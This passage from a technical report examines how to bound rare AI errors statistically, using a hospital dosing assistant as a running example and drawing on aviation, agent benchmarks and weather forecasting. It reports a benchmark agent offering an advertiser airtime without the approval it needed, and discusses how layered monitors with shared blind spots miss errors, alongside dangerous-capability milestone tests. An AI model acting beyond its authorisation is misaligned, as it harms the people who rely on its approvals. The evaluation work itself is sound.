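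Kaur also finds that a well-chosen attack can replace thousands of ordinary prompts. Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that a model is unsafe by nine. If unsafe models gave harmful responses to 0.1% of ordinary prompts and safe models to 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a harmful response to lower the odds as much. The hospitals could likewise use questions that weak assistants often get wrong, such as dose calculations that require converting units. They would need to know how often weak and strong assistants fail such questions, and the result would not give them an error rate for ordinary ones. A campaign in which each question depends on the previous answer counts as one trial, however many questions it contains.

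### Related questions

Test writers often produce many questions from one template. If the assistant handles one question about converting milligrams to milliliters correctly, it will probably handle the next one too, so the second adds less information. Let $m$ be the number of questions in each family and $\rho$ the correlation between results within a family. The design effect, a standard correction in survey statistics, gives the effective sample size:

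$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 25 questions per family and $\rho = 0.1$, the divisor is 3.4, so the effective sample size is 29% of the number of questions. By this measure, the hospitals would need about 102,000 questions instead of 29,956.

As Kaur notes, the design effect describes the variance of an estimate, so using it in the formula for a clean test is an approximation. A beta-binomial model, which lets the error rate vary from family to family, is more exact. Under this model, with rare errors and the same $m$ and $\rho$, a clean test is worth about 49% of its nominal size, and the hospitals would need about 61,000 questions. But a clean test provides no estimate of $\rho$, so the hospitals would have to take it from another test.

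Repeated answers to one question also form a family. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful, so readers can't work out the rate per response, which matters more to users. Asking the dosing assistant 1,000 questions 30 times each does not give 30,000 independent trials. If it always repeats its mistakes, the 29 extra answers to each question add no information about its error rate.

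### Aircraft, cars and slow programs

Aviation engineers faced the same problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement of fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per flight hour for critical systems in civil airliners. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years.

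In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper from the same year, Butler and Finelli calculate how long a test of such software would take. If a system fails with probability $10^{-9}$ on a ten-hour flight, its mean time to failure is $10^{10}$ hours. Testers would wait on average 1.14 million years to see one failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

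Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars in 2016. There were about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

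Fixing faults as they are found improves reliability less and less as testing goes on. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose developers repaired each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. This happens because frequent faults show up early, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

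A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in the repair except a long run without failures afterward. If the pharmacist finds an error at question 20,000 and the vendor retrains the assistant, the 19,999 earlier answers don't count toward that run because they came from a different model.

Butler and Finelli find an exception for programs that receive few inputs and run quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a program that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing, but one that receives one input a month needs 16 days. They add that someone must check whether each output is correct, which can take much longer than producing it. Many copies of the dosing assistant can produce 30,000 answers in an afternoon, but grading them would take one pharmacist more than a year. If the hospitals wanted at most one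 wrong dose a year, they would need 3 million graded answers, as many as three years of real questions would produce.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### What prior evidence, redundancy and proof can add

Earlier evidence can shorten a test by making high error rates implausible. Suppose that, after a trial at another hospital, the pharmacists are 90% sure the assistant errs on 1 in 10,000 questions and assign the other 10% to a rate of 1 in 1,000. After 2,995 correct answers, the probability of the higher rate falls from 10% to 0.7%. If the higher rate is instead 2 in 10,000, its probability falls only to 7.6%. The test can rule out an error rate far above the target, but confidence that the assistant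 meets the target exactly comes almost entirely from the earlier trial.

Without such evidence, a clean record is a weak basis for predicting future errors. Someone who starts by considering every error rate from 0 to 1 equally likely and then sees $n$ correct answers should assign a probability of $(n+1)/(2n+1)$, about one half, to the next $n$ answers all being correct.

Redundancy would reduce the testing required if models made independent errors, but they can share mistakes. With independent errors, 299 correct answers from each of the two assistants in the earlier example would establish an error rate of 1% for each, and so a rate of 1 in 10,000 for both failing together. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence at ultra-high reliability, and that general arguments for it are too weak to justify assuming it. To measure directly how often both assistants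 fail together, the hospitals would again need about 30,000 questions. Still, in *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini see clear evidence that separately designed versions of a program are more reliable together than a single version.

Proof and complete automatic checks need no sampling, but they work only for properties that someone can state precisely. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues, 2026), four language models translated descriptions of systems into a formal design language. A program checked each draft for violations such as references to undefined parts, and the model revised the draft until none remained. Only 51% of first drafts passed, but all 604 passed after revision. The checker doesn't test whether a design matches the description, so a design for a blood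 glucose meter could pass without the low-battery alarm that the description called for.

The hospitals could use such a check to block every dose above the maximum in their drug guide. That would eliminate one class of error without statistical testing, if the guide and the patient's recorded weight are correct. A dose that is too low, or meant for another condition, would still pass.

Proofs are more practical for systems built with them in mind. The NASA paper *Design for Validation* proposes designing a system so that its reliability does not depend directly on quantities nobody can determine accurately. Its cautionary example is the Airbus A320, which British regulators certified although their head of avionics admitted that they could not fully verify its software.

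Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining different types of evidence lets engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but not the ultra-high levels that some uses require. The hospitals' target is much less strict, so combined evidence can help them more.

### Forecasting failures rarer than the test can show

A test that only counts errors does not detect near misses. If the assistant gives the right dose but would give a wrong one in 1% of repeated samples, that test records a success. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses such probabilities of a wrong answer to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test.

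Their method first measures, for each question $i$, the probability $p_i$ that the model produces the unwanted output. It converts this into a score, $\psi_i = -\ln(-\ln p_i)$, which rises with $p_i$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of very large observations, implies that for a broad class of distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If $Q(n)$ is the score that only 1 question in $n$ exceeds, then for large $n$

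$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger $n$. On this line, $-\ln p$ shrinks by a constant factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 questions have a failure probability of at least 0.0001, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at least 0.001. Then $-\ln p$ falls from 9.21 to 6.91, or by a quarter. It falls by another quarter to 5.18 for the riskiest 1 in 10,000, which is a probability of about 0.006, and by another quarter for the riskiest 1 in 100,000, which is a probability of about 0.02.

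The researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest failure probability of any single question in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

Such forecasts are better for spotting a looming problem than for showing that the assistant meets a target, because a factor of ten is the difference between 100 and 1,000 wrong doses a year. They assume that test questions and real ones come from the same source and that the pattern continues beyond the data. They are also sensitive to which questions are in the test, because each line is based on only ten scores.

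The method also has difficulty with factual errors because it extrapolates from near misses. A model that has learned an outdated dose for one drug may repeat it every time, with no near misses on other drugs that would help testers predict the error.

### Looking where errors are likely

Importance sampling tests risky questions more often than they occur in use and then corrects for the imbalance. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) applies the idea to unwanted model outputs. Let $p(x)$ be the frequency of question $x$ in use, $q(x)$ its frequency in the test, and $e_i$ 1 if answer $i$ is wrong and 0 otherwise. The estimated error rate is

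$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

The estimate is unbiased if the test includes every type of question on which errors occur. Suppose 1% of nurses' questions concern patients with kidney failure, and the assistant errs on 1% of those and on no others. Its overall error rate is 1 in 10,000, so an ordinary test of 10,000 questions would produce one error on average. If half the test questions concern kidney failure, the pharmacist finds about 50 errors. Each error has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, so the estimate is again 1 in 10,000, but its standard error is about 14% of its value instead of 100%.

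This gain depends on knowing where the errors are. The other 5,000 questions have a weight of 1.98 each, so a single error among them would triple the estimate. Even with no errors among them, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.06% for the error rate on ordinary patients, or about 600 wrong doses a year.

A computer can also search for risky inputs, though it may miss the rarest failures. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that importance sampling often finds no example of the rarest outputs and then returns an estimate of zero. Their alternative, multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into more common steps. A 1-in-a-million event, for example, could consist of six steps, each with probability 1 in 10. At each step, the method keeps the cases closest to failure and generates variations on them. Parulekar and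 Liu tested it only on transformers with one to four layers, and its estimates depend on how well a fitted distribution matches the model's real activations.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to partly written answers. The method copies answers that seem likely to reach the rare outcome and drops some of the others, adjusting the weights so that the estimate stays unbiased. For an outcome with a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000, the best version was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, but its estimates still varied between runs by more than the probability itself. A version that grouped answers at random was less efficient than ordinary sampling.

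The method estimates the risk for one fixed prompt and needs a program that scores the outcome. The hospitals could use it to study a question they already know is dangerous, but not to find the dangerous questions among a million.

### When the questions in use differ from the test

All these bounds apply only to the population the test questions came from. Kaur shows that a test with no errors on one population puts no limit on the error rate in another, unless some assumption links the two. An assistant that fails only on questions about newborns will pass a test of any length that contains no such questions. Its error rate could then be 1% in a hospital where 1% of questions concern newborns, or 10,000 wrong doses a year, and 100% in a neonatal ward.

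One possible link is a limit on how far the mix of questions changes. If no type of question is more than $w$ times as common in use as in the test, and the error rate for each type stays the same, then

$$\text{error rate in use} \le w \times \text{error rate in the test}$$

The specialist hospital in the earlier example, which asks about rare drugs five times as often, has $w = 5$. Even if the test rules out an error rate above 0.01%, the bound for that hospital is 0.05%. A type of question missing from the test makes $w$ infinite. Littlewood and Strigini likewise warned that testers could not use a program's reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another.

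To see how closely safety tests resemble ordinary use, Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. On two measures of textual similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 against each other, but about 0.06 against users' messages. Some gap is unavoidable because the tests collect harmful requests on purpose, and Kaur points out that the test prompts may still resemble real attacks. Similar wording also doesn't guarantee similar error rates, since a question about a newborn can differ from one about an adult by a single word.

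### Zeros without denominators

A reader can apply these formulas only if the developer reports how many trials it ran. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) looked for zero or near-zero results in reports that eight AI developers published from January 2025 to August 2026. Three of the selected reports gave a count, all for tests of dangerous abilities, where success is the unwanted result. OpenAI reported 0 successes in 10 attempts at one task, Anthropic 0 of 4 tasks solved, and Google DeepMind 0 of 13. Even if the trials had been independent and representative, the upper bounds on the success rates would be 26%, 53% and 21%.

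The claims selected from Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft had no denominator. Only Microsoft's claimed a rate of zero, for defects related to self-harm. Singh found no suitable document from Mistral. Because the audit picked one claim per developer by a fixed rule, it does not show how common the omission is. Kaur's preliminary review of nine developer reports found only one harm rate with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

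Missing sample sizes are a problem in technical research too. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited 16 claims about models that developers had shrunk to save computation. It could not assess five of the claims, in four cases because the reports left out information such as the sample size or the baseline.

The denominator must also be in the right unit. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI systems that write medical notes, does not compare its error rates per note with other studies' rates per sentence or per case. It also records error types that nobody checked for as "not measured" instead of zero. If a pharmacist checks doses but not drug interactions, a report of no errors covers only doses.

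An automated test that counts errors will report zero if it examines nothing. *Silent Success* (2026) describes a software check that passed this way. The paper recommends reporting the number of cases examined alongside every verdict, adding a third verdict of "unable to determine" that blocks release, and trying the check on an input for which nothing runs.

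## Errors over long tasks and layered checks

In an AI agent, a language model works through a task in steps, using tools such as search, databases and email. Suppose the hospitals let the dosing assistant act as an agent that reads the patient's record, finds the drug in the guide, calculates the dose and enters the order. If it reads the wrong weight at the start, the dose will be wrong even if it does everything else correctly.

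### From step errors to task errors

If each of $T$ steps succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the task, the task succeeds with probability $p^T$. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) calculates that steps with 99% reliability give a success rate of 90% over 10 steps, 61% over 50 and 37% over 100. To complete 100 steps 99% of the time, an agent needs $p = 0.99^{1/100}$, or about 99.99% per step.

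Testing the steps separately doesn't reduce the evidence needed. If an order takes 20 steps and at most 1 order in 10,000 may be wrong, each step may fail at most once in 200,000 times. By the zero-failure bound, showing this takes about 600,000 steps without an error, the number in 30,000 complete orders.

Steps are rarely independent. The exact formula multiplies conditional probabilities:

$$\Pr(\text{all steps right}) = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_T$$

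Here $q_t$ is the probability that step $t$ is right given that all earlier steps were right. It can differ from the step's overall accuracy. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that depend on the same coin toss, so each is right half the time. Multiplying the two accuracies gives a quarter. But if both steps succeed on heads, the whole task succeeds half the time, and if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the task always fails. A confidence of 0.5 in each step is perfectly calibrated in both cases.

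If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each of 100 steps right, its success rate on the whole task could be anywhere from 0 to 99%. The chance that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the steps' failure rates, so at 99.99% per step the agent completes at least 99% of tasks, however its errors are related.

### Repaired errors and lasting damage

An agent can sometimes notice and repair an error. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the agent repairs 90% of its errors, 0.1% of steps leave an unrepaired error, and the success rate over 100 independent steps rises from 37% to 90%.

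Lin and colleagues measured what happens after an error in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has up to 50 steps to complete a chore. They counted a step as wrong if it increased the number of steps an expert planning program would need to finish. For a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, multiplying the step accuracies gave a 49% chance that the first 20 steps would all be right. The actual figure was 62%, because errors clustered in some runs while others had none.

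Recovering from an error was usually not enough to complete the chore. In runs with errors, the agent got back to where it had been before its first error 60% of the time but completed the chore only 10% of the time, compared with 51% across all runs. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps the agent spent undoing the damage.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

If an agent attempts a task $k$ times, with success probability $p$ each time, then

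$$\Pr(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \Pr(\text{success every time}) = p^k$$

If a model has a probability $p = 0.9$ of succeeding at a task on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of $k = 3$ attempts succeeds is $1 - (1 - p)^k = 99.9\%$, and the chance that all three succeed is $p^k = 72.9\%$. Researchers call the averages of these two probabilities over a set of tasks pass@k and pass^k, respectively.

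Three benchmarks show how far apart the two measures can be. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a simulated workday in which language models played their coworkers. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) used 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) tested an agent that operates a computer.

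| Agent | Source | Runs per task | One run | At least once | Every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | Barres and colleagues | 3 | 68.2% | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Li and colleagues | 20 | 66.5% | not listed | 47.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Li and colleagues | 20 | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |
| Agent S3 with GPT-5 | *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* | 10 | not listed | about 78% | about 36% |

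If GPT-6.2 Astra had the same 68.2% chance of success on every task, then in three attempts it would succeed at least once on 97% of tasks and every time on 32%. The actual figures are closer together because it handles some tasks reliably and usually fails others, where retrying helps little. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GPT-6 Astra got each task of one type right either on all three attempts or on none.

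Pass@k is the relevant measure only if someone can pick out the successful attempt and the failed ones do no harm. In one CoworkerBench task, GPT-6.2 Astra worked as a television programming director who needed the sales manager's approval before offering an advertiser a new slot. It passed one of three runs. In the other two it offered airtime without approval, and in one of those it tried to withdraw the offer after the advertiser had already received it. Failures can also be hard to notice. Li and colleagues found that many failed runs ended normally after valid changes to the records.

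### Running the same prompt 100 times

Safety benchmarks often use one to three responses per prompt. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared 3 runs per prompt with 100, using about 90 prompts from a safety benchmark. The four models, which included GPT-4o, were small or are now old. Failures were harmful responses, missing refusals and gibberish, not factual errors.

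For every model, fewer prompts had no failures after 100 runs than after 3. Intermittent failures would produce this pattern. A prompt that fails in 2% of runs has a 94% chance of passing 3 runs but a 13% chance of passing 100. The runs used temperature 0, at which a model is supposed to pick the most probable token every time, so a low temperature doesn't guarantee consistent behavior.

The results depend heavily on what counts as a failure. Broadwater projects 5,361 harmful responses per 100,000 for Gemma 3N and 1,262 for GPT-OSS-20B, a ratio of about 4 to 1. The ratio rises to 11 to 1 when missing refusals are also counted, then falls to 2.5 to 1 when gibberish is added. The 9,000 responses from each model help identify which of the 90 prompts are risky, but they provide much less information about other prompts.

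### What an agent's confidence refers to

An agent's confidence can refer to its next action, to whether its plan is feasible, or to whether the final result will be right. An agent can be overconfident about one of these and underconfident about another. Lin and colleagues reviewed 120 papers and classified them by the source of uncertainty, the method of estimating it and the stage of the task. They then ran an experiment in which agents gave one number at every step for their confidence in the current action and another for the probability that the whole task would succeed.

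The experiment compared the stated probability of success with the product of the step confidences so far. As a baseline, it used a formula that knows only how many steps have passed. The table gives AUROC for predicting success, with ECE over all steps in parentheses:

| Task and model | Stated probability of success | Product of step confidences | Step number only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.591 (0.125) | 0.630 (0.084) | 0.562 (0.046) |
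| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.533 (0.209) | 0.732 (0.193) | 0.755 (0.021) |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.293 (0.650) | 0.662 (0.093) | 0.768 (0.009) |

The baseline has an advantage in ECE because the researchers fitted it to completed runs, but that doesn't explain its higher AUROC on ALFWorld. Llama's stated probability there tended to be higher in failed runs than in successful ones. On HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence ranked runs better than the step number did. But its stated probability had an ECE of 0.248, twice that of the smaller Qwen model, even though Gemini answered more questions correctly.

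In every test, agents were overconfident late in a run. On HotpotQA, Qwen's stated probability was 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Longer runs succeeded less often (77% of three-step runs, 13% of those that reached the six-step limit), but Qwen's confidence didn't fall to match. Recalibrating on all steps together cut ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. A hospital would therefore need to check calibration separately for early and late steps.

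### Why methods for single answers transfer poorly

Multiplying the confidences of individual steps compounds any overconfidence in them. If an agent states 0.95 confidence in each of four independent steps but is right 80% of the time on each, the product is 0.81, while the true success rate is 0.41. When Lin and colleagues chained four unrelated questions together, expected calibration error was 0.36 to 0.53 on the chain, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 on single questions.

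Agreement among samples is harder to define for actions than for answers. Different database queries can return the same result, and a repeated query can return something new if the data has changed. Drawing ten samples at each of 50 steps also takes 500 generations, and an agent can't safely repeat a step that sends an email. Standard conformal guarantees fail because each step depends on earlier ones, which breaks exchangeability. Probes on hidden states use little enough compute to run at every step, but Lin and colleagues found no study of whether a probe trained on factual questions can detect wrong actions.

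Even a calibrated probability of failure doesn't determine when a person should step in. Lin and colleagues adopt a measure that compares the expected value $U$ of the outcome with and without an intervention:

$$A = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{intervene}] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{continue}]$$

An intervention is worthwhile if $A$ exceeds its cost. At the same 2% risk of error, the dosing agent could reasonably draft an order by itself, because a draft is easy to correct, but it should ask a pharmacist before submitting the order.

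### Checks that miss the same errors

The hospitals could have a second model check every dose, followed by a pharmacist. Suppose the assistant gives 10,000 wrong doses a year and each check misses 10% of them. The number that reaches nurses depends on how often both checks miss the same error:

| Relation between the checks | Errors both miss | Wrong doses a year |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 100 |
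| Shared blind spot covering 5% of errors | at least 5% | at least 500 |
| Worst case | 10% | 1,000 |

Only independent checks meet the hospitals' target of 100. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two miss rates, the worst case is

$$\Pr(\text{both miss}) \le \min(m_1, m_2)$$

This bound requires no independence, but it treats the second check as if it added nothing. For a tighter estimate, the hospitals need to know how often the pharmacist misses errors that the checking model missed. If that rate is 50%, the two checks together miss 5% of errors, even if the pharmacist catches 90% overall. The next section covers evidence on human reviewers.

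A checking model may miss far more than 10% of errors. When Barres and colleagues asked five models to grade agents' workdays without the benchmark's list of checks, four of them missed more than half of the failed runs. Adding more models may not help either, because they can share mistakes. If they always vote the same way, their combined vote is no more reliable than a single model's. Lin and colleagues add that one confident wrong message can spread through a group of models that discuss their answers.

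The effect of correlation reverses when every layer must work. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose separate safety layers for an agent's plan, its surroundings and its physical movements. If the layers work with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, then

$$\Pr(\text{all three work}) \ge p_1 + p_2 + p_3 - 2$$

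With 99% for each layer, the bound is 97%, almost the same as under independence. If the layers share a language model and tend to fail together, assuming independence underestimates the safety of this system, but it overestimates safety when two such checks are meant to catch the same error.

### Certifying a long task by its milestones

Developers also test whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring computing resources on its own. To reach this unwanted outcome, the agent must pass every milestone in the task. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues tested agents on each milestone separately, starting each test from a prepared state.

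Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, reanalyzed one of those tests, in which the agent failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would give an upper bound of 8.8% on its success rate, at 97.5% confidence. The milestone record gives a much smaller upper bound. In the worst case compatible with that record at the same confidence, the agent would have an 8.8% chance at every milestone and would complete all four in a row with probability $0.088^4$, or about 1 in 16,600.

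In real use an agent may try many times. With $k$ milestones, each passed with a small probability $p$, the chance of finishing within $B$ attempts at single milestones is approximately

$$B\,p^k \;\text{ if a failure erases all progress}, \qquad \frac{(Bp)^k}{k!} \;\text{ if the agent keeps its progress}$$

These approximations hold when the overall chance of finishing is small. To keep that chance below 1% when each failure sends the agent back to the start, the record supports a limit of 169 attempts using a formula, or 185 using a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the supported limit is only 10.

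The calculation assumes that the agent can't skip a milestone or find another route. It also assumes that the agent's chance of passing each milestone in real use, whatever happened earlier, is no higher than when it starts from the prepared state. The test can't check this second assumption. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give the example of a hidden factor that, with probability $r$, makes every attempt in a campaign succeed. Testing each milestone in a fresh campaign then gives a success rate of $r$, but a campaign with two milestones also succeeds with probability $r$, not $r^2$. If arbitrary dependence of this kind is possible, milestone tests have no advantage over testing the whole task.

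The same method could reduce the hospitals' testing, because a wrong dose reaches a nurse only if the assistant makes an error and both the checking model and the pharmacist miss it. Suppose the assistant answers all 299 test questions correctly, the model catches all 29 planted errors, and the pharmacist catches all 29 errors in a set that the model missed. If more than 1 in 10,000 answers led to a wrong dose reaching a nurse, the assistant's error rate would have to be above 1%, or the model's or pharmacist's miss rate above 10%. In any of these cases, results this good would have less than a 5% chance.

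This test needs far fewer than 29,956 graded answers, although the hospitals might have to plant about 290 errors to find 29 that the model misses. It also works only if the planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones. If the hospitals plant misplaced decimal points but the assistant's real errors are outdated doses, the checks could pass the test and still miss most of the errors that matter.

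## Error rates measured in weather forecasting, medicine and law

Measuring errors in real use requires someone to find out what the right answer was. Fields differ in how soon that happens and how sure the answer is:

| Field | When the truth arrives | Who or what settles it | Cases checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Within hours or days | Observations | Nearly every forecast |
| Medicine | After weeks, or never | Later tests, or physicians' opinions | Small samples |
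| Law | In minutes for an invented citation, much later or never for a bad argument | Court records, opponents and judges | Mostly filings that someone challenges |

### How forecasters check an ensemble

Traditional weather models solve the equations of physics. Generative models learn from decades of past weather and sample possible futures. Each sample is called a member, and the members together form an ensemble.

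If an ensemble is calibrated, the real weather behaves like one more member, so it should be about as far from the ensemble's average as a typical member is. Forecasters test this with the spread/skill ratio. Over $K$ forecasts, let $s_k^2$ be the variance of the members in forecast $k$, $\bar x_k$ their average, and $y_k$ what actually happened. Then

$$\text{spread/skill} = \frac{\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k s_k^2}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\bar x_k - y_k)^2}}$$

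If the members of an ensemble typically differ from their average by 2°C, but the average misses the real temperature by 2.5°C, the ratio of spread to error is 0.8 and the ensemble is overconfident. A ratio above 1 means it is underconfident. Small ensembles need a correction because their average is partly random. Without it, even a perfectly calibrated ensemble of nine members would have a ratio of about 0.95.

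A ratio of 1 can hide errors that cancel out. If the spread is 1°C and the error 2°C on stormy days, and the reverse on an equal number of calm days, the ratio is 1 even though the ensemble is badly overconfident in storms. Forecasters therefore also sort the members and record where the real value falls among them. With nine members, each of the ten possible positions should come up 10% of the time. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) applies both tests to a generative model's forecasts for 2020. The ratio at five days was between 0.97 and 1.00 for every quantity tested, and the positions were nearly uniform. The real temperature near the ground fell in the lowest or highest position slightly too often.

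Models differ more than this result suggests. *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* (2026) gives ratios of 1.03 to 1.24 for GenCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model, and 0.89 to 0.97 for its successor, FGN.

### Forecasting hurricanes

Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones, which builds on FGN, is the best-documented case of a generative model in operational use. Alet, Andersson and colleagues trained it on global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 storms (*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, 2026). It produces 50 or more possible futures, each up to 15 days long. For each test year, they retrained the model on data that ended the year before, so the test storms could not have leaked into training.

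In 2023 and 2024, the ensemble's average position for a storm five days ahead was off by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for the leading physics-based ensemble, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The spread/skill ratio for storm position was close to 1 at most forecast lengths. For maximum wind speed, the model was slightly overconfident but much better calibrated than the two ensembles it was compared with. Successive forecasts of one storm tend to share errors, so Alet and colleagues resampled whole storms when testing whether the improvements could be due to chance.

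Rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in 24 hours, is the hardest part to forecast. One standard score is the number of correct warnings divided by the number of cases in which the model gave a warning, the storm rapidly intensified, or both. The new model raised this score from just under 0.3 to 0.5, so half of those cases were still misses or false alarms. But its probabilities for rapid intensification were generally reliable, so forecasters can use them even though no single warning is certain.

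Alet and colleagues also measured the value of the forecasts to someone who must decide whether to prepare for a storm. If preparing costs $C$ and prevents a loss of $L$, it is worthwhile when the probability of damaging winds exceeds $C/L$. An ensemble of 50 members can express probabilities only in steps of 2%, which is too coarse when $C/L$ is 0.001. At that ratio, forecasts from a 1,000-member ensemble seven days ahead were more useful than those from a 50-member ensemble five days ahead. Even 1,000 members give only a rough estimate of such a small probability. If the true chance is 0.1%, there is a 37% chance that no member contains the event.

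The model has also done well in live use. The US National Hurricane Center found that in 2025 the model's average forecast of storm tracks was slightly more accurate at short range than the center's official forecasts. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that through September 6, 2026, the model had lower track errors than the official forecasts and every other publicly available model in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific.

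A model can predict one quantity well and another poorly. The European Centre's AI model predicted storm tracks very well in 2025 but had essentially no skill on intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a persistent tendency of AI weather models to underestimate storm intensity.

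### Weather that breaks records

Record-breaking weather tests whether a model can predict something more extreme than its training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which a location broke its 1979–2017 record for that calendar month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. Neighboring locations often broke records in the same event, so the number of independent events is much smaller.

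Most of the AI models in the study beat the European Centre's physics-based forecast on ordinary temperatures, but the physics-based forecast was better on record temperatures at almost every forecast length. The AI models' forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. The AI models also tended to fail on the same events.

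All the models in that study give a single forecast instead of an ensemble. Training usually rewards such a model for predicting the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 10% chance of 45°C and a 90% chance of 38°C, the average is 38.7°C, and a forecast of that average doesn't show that 45°C is possible. An ensemble can represent the 10% chance by having a tenth of its members predict 45°C.

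Two studies from October 2026 found that AI ensembles forecast record temperatures better than physics-based ensembles. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) tested GenCast and FGN on 2022 temperatures against the European Centre's ensemble, both as issued and after statistical correction. *Beyond the record* (2026) found that four AI ensembles scored better than the physics-based ensemble on temperatures beyond local records, although results for wind were mixed. Part of the gain came from fewer false alarms, and the models' probabilities for records could still be too high or too low.

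These results refute the general claim that AI models cannot forecast beyond the records in their training data. They do not show that records occur 5% of the time when a model gives them a 5% chance. *Beyond the record* also found that the ranking of single-forecast models on temperature could reverse when the researchers used a different dataset as the truth, so even in weather forecasting, uncertainty in the reference data can affect the result.

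### Medical benchmarks and real care

A patient who gets worse after a wrong dose might have got worse anyway, so outcomes alone rarely reveal a model's errors. Researchers usually compare the model's answers with reference answers or ask physicians to judge them.

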